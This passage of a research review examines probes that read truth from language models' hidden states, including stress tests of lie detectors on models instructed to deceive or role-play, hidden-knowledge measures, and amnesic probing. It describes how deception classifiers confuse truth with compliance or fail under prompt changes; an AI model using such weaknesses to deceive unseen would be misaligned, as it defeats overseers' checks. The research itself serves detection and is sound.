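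Jayabahu's experiments also bear on Haller and colleagues' practice of training a new classifier for each condition. With Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu changed the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals and compared a newly trained classifier with one kept from a reference prompt. For one wording, both classifiers were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the new one scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Retraining had produced a low score even though the information was present. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of statement, so they avoided this particular ambiguity. Researchers should still try the old classifier on the altered statements too, because if it beats the retrained one, the low score came from the retraining.

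Retraining a classifier sometimes works better than keeping the old one. When Jayabahu applied classifiers trained on the game with a stated value to the game where the model had to infer the value, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained classifiers reached 1.000.

### Role-play

Role-play is a more natural way to separate truth from obedience, because a model playing a flat-earther follows its instructions by saying false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the models demonstrably had the relevant information. The final dataset contains 8,916 answers.

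In this form, the prompt gives away the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character prompt. In three further tests, they set truth against one other property at a time:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable.
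- A character's belief: the prompt says, for example, that "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13" but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B for some of the earlier linear classifiers and for a new one.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
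|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New classifier | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

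The AUC of the classifier based on replies to "Did you lie?" drops from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the same prompt. Every earlier classifier failed at least one of the three further tests, and nearly all fell far below chance on compliance. For the statements written as chat replies, this is because the user in the training prompts asked the model to state a fact, so only true statements complied with the request.

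Von Klinski and colleagues built the new classifier by adding questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which fills in the right-hand column of the Dante table, so its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is more informative because its training included no characters. But other properties that nobody has tested may still confound the classifier. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" classifier was almost perfect on all three further tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

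Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth classifiers to study the model rather than to test the classifiers. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and scored false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model on answers written in character made it identify as the figure 98% of the time but raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. For comparison, a training method that makes a model broadly harmful raised the scores of false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28.

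During role-play, however, false statements that the figure would have believed kept higher scores than false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The model could be partly adopting the figure's view of what is true, or the classifier could be partly tracking how well a statement fits the context. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They trained these classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, which were also the source of the training data for the two classifiers at the top of the table above. Both of those classifiers confused truth with compliance.

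## Comparing what hidden states contain with what the model says

Classifiers can sometimes recover the truth from a model whose prompt or training led it to answer falsely. Several groups have asked whether the same happens with ordinary questions, where neither the prompt nor the training encourages a false answer. If it does, prompt probes miss facts that the model has stored. The result depends heavily on whether researchers measure the model's output by the answer it writes, the probability it assigns to that answer, or its response when asked whether the answer is right.

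### Detecting a model's errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear classifiers to predict the mark from a hidden state. Most earlier researchers had used the hidden state at the end of the question or reply. The classifiers predicted the mark better from hidden states at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

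| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score of any answer token | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Classifier, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Classifier, answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The best classifier beat the best output score by 0.10 on Mistral but only 0.04 on Llama. When Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the output score.

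These AUCs compare answers to different questions, so a classifier can do well by detecting which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, including how obscure the question was. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem because the difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

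Orgad and colleagues also compared answers to the same question by sampling 30 and having the classifier choose one. This raised accuracy on all three datasets they tried. On TriviaQA, the gain was small where the model mostly answered correctly, but reached 30 to 40 points for some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They concluded that a model may encode the right answer and still repeatedly generate a wrong one. The largest gains somewhat overstate the classifier's advantage, because they sorted the questions by the model's own sampled answers, and choosing the most frequent answer is bound to fail where most of those answers are wrong.

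### Knowledge as correct ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition that researchers can compute. They take a question, a set of right answers, a set of wrong answers of the same type, and any method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

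Suppose the question is where Dante was born. The right answers "Florence" and "Firenze" score 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong answers "Rome", "Venice" and "Ravenna" score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. "Florence" scores higher than all three wrong answers. "Firenze" scores higher than "Ravenna", lower than "Rome" and the same as "Venice", and a tie counts as a failure. The method therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and *K* is 4/6, or 67%.

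The full definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

This definition is stricter than Orgad and colleagues' test of error detection. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so a classifier that only recognises hard questions has no advantage. The definition also counts all plausible answers, so a model gets no credit for ranking "Florence" above an absurd alternative if it ranks "Rome" higher still.

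### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations: whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and it is usually clear whether an answer is correct. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

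For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. If the answer in the dataset was not among them, they added it. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand. They then scored every answer in four ways:

- the probability that the model generates the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
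- P(True), the model's own verdict on the answer, here with the replies "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect
- the output of a linear classifier trained on hidden states

They trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's right answer and a wrong one, obtained by sampling with settings that make unlikely words more common. They included only questions the model could answer so that the classifier would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than known questions from unknown ones.

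One question put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores of the two right answers and four wrong ones.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
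| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The classifier gives even the best answer a score below 0.5, so it would label all six answers incorrect if it classified each one separately. But it ranks them perfectly, and *K* depends only on the ranking.

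The classifier had a higher average *K* than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score. Without it, Llama's gap would have been considerably larger, so these models are better at recognising a right answer than at producing it.

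For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues see this as a basic limit on how models generate text. But an answer with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time, so the model might still generate some of these answers occasionally. A classifier that ordered answers at random would also rank the right one first 20% of the time when there are four wrong answers, as in the Volvo question, but only 1% of the time when there are 99 wrong answers. How much of the 9% is due to chance therefore depends on how many different wrong answers each model gave.

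Using the classifier to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable of the sampled answers and 23.7% for the one the classifier ranked highest. When the candidates always included the right answer, the classifier's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

### What else could produce the gap

The classifier learned from labelled facts, but the external scores came from a prompt with no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the classifier's training data, but the training and test questions covered the same four relations. The classifier could have learned which record labels are common, or that company names in the dataset tend to be complete, as in "Volvo Buses". Common answers can't explain the whole gap, because it also appeared for spouses, and few people are the right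 answer to two questions about spouses. Training a classifier on the text of the answers instead of the hidden states would test whether other patterns in the answers contribute to the gap.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) also compared classifiers trained on labels with the answers of models that had no such training, using GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's own verdicts were right 50.4% of the time and a linear classifier's 71.0%. The paper then gave the model's answers the benefit of labels too, by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on questions with right answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than a classifier on the original model on two of three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. Fine-tuning can add abilities that the original model lacked, so this doesn't prove that the original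 output contained the information, but it makes a classifier's lead over an untrained prompt much less surprising.

Liu and colleagues also looked at individual cases where the classifier and the output disagreed. In most of them, at least one of the two predictions had low confidence. Cases where the classifier was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the classifier also made many errors. Averaging the two predictions was often more accurate than using either one alone, which suggests that the classifier's predictions are not just a more accurate version of the output's.

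Another control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer it correctly. Hidden states from one of the other models mostly worked about as well as the model's own. However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a classifier could use one model's success to predict another's. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

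This is good evidence that hidden states carry some information about what a particular model can recall. The advantage is small, though, and it is in predicting whether the model will succeed, not in identifying the right answer. The same control would help interpret Gekhman and colleagues' rankings. If Llama's hidden states ranked answers as well as Gemma's did, we would learn little from the ranking about what Gemma in particular has stored.

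The prompt may also make the external scores too low. Although the definition of *K* averages over wordings, the experiment used one wording per question because sampling and judging 1,000 answers takes a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that another prompt would elicit, as Jiang and colleagues argued about BERT. The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested could reproduce nearly all the facts in context, but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when asked questions without reasoning first. Letting models reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

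Their definitions account for part of that difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually succeeds on at least one of two tasks that supply the original context. It counts as known only if the model usually succeeds on all four questions, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. But the effect of reasoning does not depend on these different standards, because Calderon and colleagues applied the same strict standard with and without reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, similarly found that reasoning produced right answers that were otherwise "effectively unreachable", even for simple questions that need no intermediate steps. They also found that false statements made during the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

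### A model that always answers YES

A model's output probabilities can contain information that is missing from its written answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

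The arguments had 30 different logical structures. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states for 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The classifier separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly (AUC 0.96), even though the model's answers showed no ability to do the task.

They then computed the output margin:

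margin = output score for YES − output score for NO

The model answers YES when the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. All four margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But the valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes all four answers correct without any access to hidden states.

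Qwen3-0.6B's margins followed this pattern, with an AUC of 0.89 even though all of them were positive and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but left the order of the conclusions largely unchanged.

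| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of classifier | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a different reason: 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. This does not affect the margin, which uses the scores for both words whatever the model then writes.

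Correcting the threshold recovered only 31 of the 40 points between the smallest model's written answers and its classifier, which was right 89.8% of the time. Some of the classifier's success also had nothing to do with logic. Many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves, so a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.82 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises. The best evidence that the model had computed whether the argument was valid comes from conclusions that differed only in who did what to whom, for which the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

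### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent information

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the classifier together to distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Case | AUC of output margin | AUC of classifier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated output | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed information | Near 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
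| Absent information | Low | Equally low | None of these |

Qwen3-0.6B's logical judgements mostly belong to the first case. To test whether the method could also detect when information was absent, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the classifier, so the hidden states held some information that the margin lacked. On paths of four to six moves, they were 0.54 and 0.58, which is close to the third case, although the hidden states could still hold information that a linear classifier misses.

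Some results fit none of the three cases. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. The output did distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but with the letters reversed, and moving the threshold can't correct that.

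Across five models and 90 other prompts with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The ranking changed much less. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in yes-or-no tests may therefore come from a moving threshold.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them, which is closer to Orgad and colleagues' experiment. They compared a classifier on hidden states with a baseline that used ten features of the written text, such as its length and format. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the baseline had an AUC of 0.87 on new structures and the classifier 0.86. When they judged the 4B model's answers more carefully, the baseline led by 12 to 13 points. The models' wrong answers were mostly fragments and incomplete conclusions, so the text itself showed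 which answers were wrong.

This result doesn't transfer directly to factual questions. "Venice" and "Florence", for example, are both complete answers of similar length, so ten features of format would hardly distinguish them.

### How the choice of baseline decides the result

Comparing probes with written answers produces the largest gaps. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50 to 70% of them correctly, while linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states got 93 to 99% right.

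At least part of this gap looks like miscalibrated output. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, which was the right answer in the one example in the prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in that example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Every model did better with more examples in the prompt. Yuchi and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with the margin between the model's scores for the two possible answers, so their results can't show whether a model has a fixed preference for one position or the information never reaches its output. Because the numbers are in the prompt, the task also tests calculation rather than stored facts.

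*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compared the accuracy of classifiers with the accuracy of a model's choices when it could see all the options. The table gives the classifier's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
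| MMLU, science and engineering | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| BBQ, age (stereotypes) | 9.3 | 29.3 |

On ordinary tests of knowledge, the classifiers were hardly more accurate than the models' own choices. The large gaps in accuracy are on tests with an unusual pattern of right answers. About half of the BBQ questions can't be answered from the information given, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option far too rarely. A classifier trained on other BBQ questions can learn to choose it more often without understanding the question any better. Similarly, a classifier trained on TruthfulQA can learn to avoid the popular answer. Park and colleagues attribute the gaps to models overriding what they have encoded. That is possible, but the accuracy figures alone can't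 distinguish it from classifiers learning how the tests were built.

As further evidence, Park and colleagues report that changing the hidden states to bring the model's choice into line with the classifier's raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. But this change could also pass on to the model what the classifier had learned from its labels. When they applied the directions found with multiple-choice questions to open questions from the same dataset, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

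In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. They compared it with fill-in scoring, which measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer after the question. The direction generally beat fill-in scoring on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

That lead over fill-in scoring is not by itself evidence of hidden knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires an internal score to beat every external one. Fill-in scoring is a weak measure of what a model's output contains, since the probability of an answer also depends on its length and on how common its words are. When the models could see all the options, Park and colleagues found little or no gap on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

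A strong baseline can also leave little room for improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output measures and then added hidden states. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, adding hidden states raised the AUC by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. The identifier alone already predicted Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions, where the baseline AUC was lower, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06.

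### Where the studies conflict

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, behind a badly placed threshold. For the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, this explanation fails. *K* depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and moving a threshold doesn't change their order. P(True) is also an output margin already. Since Gekhman and colleagues computed it over the two replies "A" and "B" alone, it equals

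P(True) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−margin))

where the margin is the score for "A" minus the score for "B". This formula always ranks answers in the same order as the margin does, and the classifier still ranked them better.

The measurements themselves are compatible because they concern different tasks. Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needed into the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tested recall of obscure facts. But the Qwen models' trouble with arbitrary letters suggests a weakness in the P(True) baseline, which also requires the model to answer with a letter. The P(True) scores can't have been reversed, since they beat the other external scores. Still, they might have ranked the answers better and narrowed the gap if the model had been told to answer YES or NO.

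The small gaps on ARC and MMLU don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues' results either. Those benchmarks give the model four options, so it only has to recognise the right one, while Gekhman and colleagues asked open questions without options. They also found that models recognise answers better than they produce them. Showing a model its own sampled answers as lettered options would make the two designs more similar.

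The main disagreement is over the answers that models never generated. Gekhman and colleagues attribute these missing answers to a limit of the generation process, while Calderon and colleagues suspect that a different prompt would bring them out. A thousand samples from one prompt can't show which view is right, because they all come from the same distribution. Rewording the questions and allowing the model to reason would show how many of the missing answers appear. The results of *Thinking to Recall* make it likely that some of them would.

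## Experiments that alter hidden states or plant known facts

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states, so some researchers change those states and check whether the output changes. Others train models on invented facts, so they know in advance which facts a probe should find.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a classifier could find a property in a model's sentence vectors even when that property was useless for the task the model was trained on. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only the roughly 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the task. They trained small pre-transformer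 models on these pairs, and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs for comparison. They then trained classifiers to predict the tense of other sentences from each model's sentence vectors. They did the same for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent for one type of model. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
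|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The classifiers did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. Much of their accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, since it fell sharply, though not to chance, when the models started with random vectors instead. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter at random, and a classifier could detect that too. It was less accurate when the model's vectors had fewer dimensions, which suggests that models keep some useless information simply because they have room for it.

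This result applies less directly to language models. They learn to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property is useful to them somewhere, but it may still play no part in a particular answer. For example, a classifier can tell from BERT's hidden state at any word in a sentence whether the subject is singular or plural. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček altered these hidden states in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* and found that BERT uses this information only at the subject and the words that agree with it. The usual measures of a classifier's success could not identify those words.

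### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the hidden states. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state the part that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered hidden states and remove its direction too.
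4. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always giving the most common label.
5. Put the altered hidden states back into the model and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

For a classifier with weights *w*, the second step replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, −2), then *w* · *h* is 1 and *w* · *w* is 5, so *h*′ is (3, 1) − 0.2 × (1, −2) = (2.8, 1.4). The classifier's total for the new hidden state is 2.8 − 2 × 1.4 = 0. The total is zero for every altered hidden state, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. If the property has more than two labels, each round removes several directions.

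Deleting anything from a hidden state could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As another control, they gave the model back the correct label and retrained its output step. If performance recovers, losing that label is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. BERT starts at 94% because its input included the word it had to predict.

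| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after random removal | Words right after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
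| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The classifiers could detect where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing part of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The errors were also consistent with losing part of speech. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and it replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say". This is fairly good evidence that BERT uses part of speech in its last layer. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions and random removal lowered accuracy almost as much.

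A failure to find an effect is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Their method also removes only what a linear classifier can read. Removing a property from an earlier layer doesn't show whether the model uses it, because later layers can restore it. When they removed part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, classifiers on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

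### What else the removal changes

The procedure assumes that a classifier's weights point only along the property it predicts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this assumption can fail even when the property alone would allow perfect accuracy. It can fail because common training methods look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and using a correlated property can widen that gap.

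Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes whether a statement about a city is true, and the second encodes how well known the city is.

| Statement | Hidden state | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| True | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| False | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| False | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

A classifier with weights (1, 0) would use only the first number and get all four statements right. The hidden states nearest its boundary would be at a distance of 1. With weights (1, 1) that distance is about 1.41, so training leads to those weights instead. Removing that direction changes the second number, which the researcher meant to keep unchanged, and the second and fourth statements are still easy to tell apart. Another round removes the remaining difference along with everything else.

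Kumar and colleagues found the same problems in experiments on four datasets. The stronger the correlation between the unwanted property and the main task, the more useful information the removal destroyed, until the model was only guessing. In some cases, a model that hadn't used the property at all either started using it or became less accurate after the removal. They point out that a researcher using amnesic probing would take such a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model used the property. Removing random directions as a comparison doesn't rule out this error, because random directions have no particular correlation with the task. Giving the label back is a better check, and in Elazar and colleagues' experiment it restored word prediction fully for part of speech but not for grammatical relations. However, the retraining could also have repaired unrelated damage.

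### Scoring an intervention

Researchers can also change a property to another value instead of deleting it, for example by making a singular subject look plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores such changes on completeness, which is how fully the property changed, and on selectivity, which here means how little other properties changed. It combines the two as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

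An intervention that leaves the hidden state unchanged has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. There is usually a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that more powerful interventions can change a property more completely but may also do more damage to other properties.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, compared several interventions on grammatical properties. These are the scores for changing the number of the subject in natural sentences with Llama 3 8B:

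| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, based on a classifier | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| One large step against a classifier | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Many small steps against a classifier | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Steps that raise the output margin | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The last method, which is their own, moves the hidden state so that the model prefers "are" to "is", without using a classifier to choose the change. They argue that a classifier's boundary may differ from the one the model uses. Their method avoids that problem, but because the change is chosen to alter the output, the altered output is poor evidence that the model normally uses the property.

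The last layer shows why. If **w**₁ is the row of the output matrix *W* that gives the score for "Florence" and **w**₂ the row for "Venice", then adding a multiple *a* of their difference to the hidden state changes the margin between them by

*a* (**w**₁ − **w**₂) · (**w**₁ − **w**₂)

This is positive whenever *a* is, regardless of the sentence's content or whether the model has learned anything about Dante. A large enough push will make any model favour "Florence". Changes along a truth direction raise the same question, since a direction may affect the output even if the model does not normally rely on it. It would be stronger evidence if removing the naturally occurring information made the right answer disappear and left other answers unchanged.

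### Features that a classifier reads and features that drive the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false. They read truth from its hidden states using Bürger and colleagues' truth direction, which works for both affirmative and negated sentences. Removing that direction at layer 20 changed 18% of the answers, so the model uses at least part of the information along it.

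Tiwari and colleagues then split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as the sum of a few of 16,384 features. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the text. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The next table shows the effect of removing 16 features at a time.

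| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both direction and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the truth direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the truth direction changed the truth score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but they changed only half as many answers. A researcher therefore can't find the features that drive the answer from a classifier's weights alone, but the top row shows that the classifier can help if the researcher also considers how strongly each feature is active.

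Removing features didn't make the model more honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This imbalance arose partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, but the model also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" ones (4%). The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct. The main results come from a single layer of one model that was instructed to deceive, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary questions.

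### Information that is readable before it has an effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading and changing hidden states over the course of training. The experiments used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The four kinds of task tested abilities such as giving the right answer despite distracting cues. For each saved model, Xun measured how well a linear classifier could read the answer from the hidden states and how well the model's own output margin separated right from wrong. Xun also tested whether adding the classifier's direction to the hidden state raised that margin.

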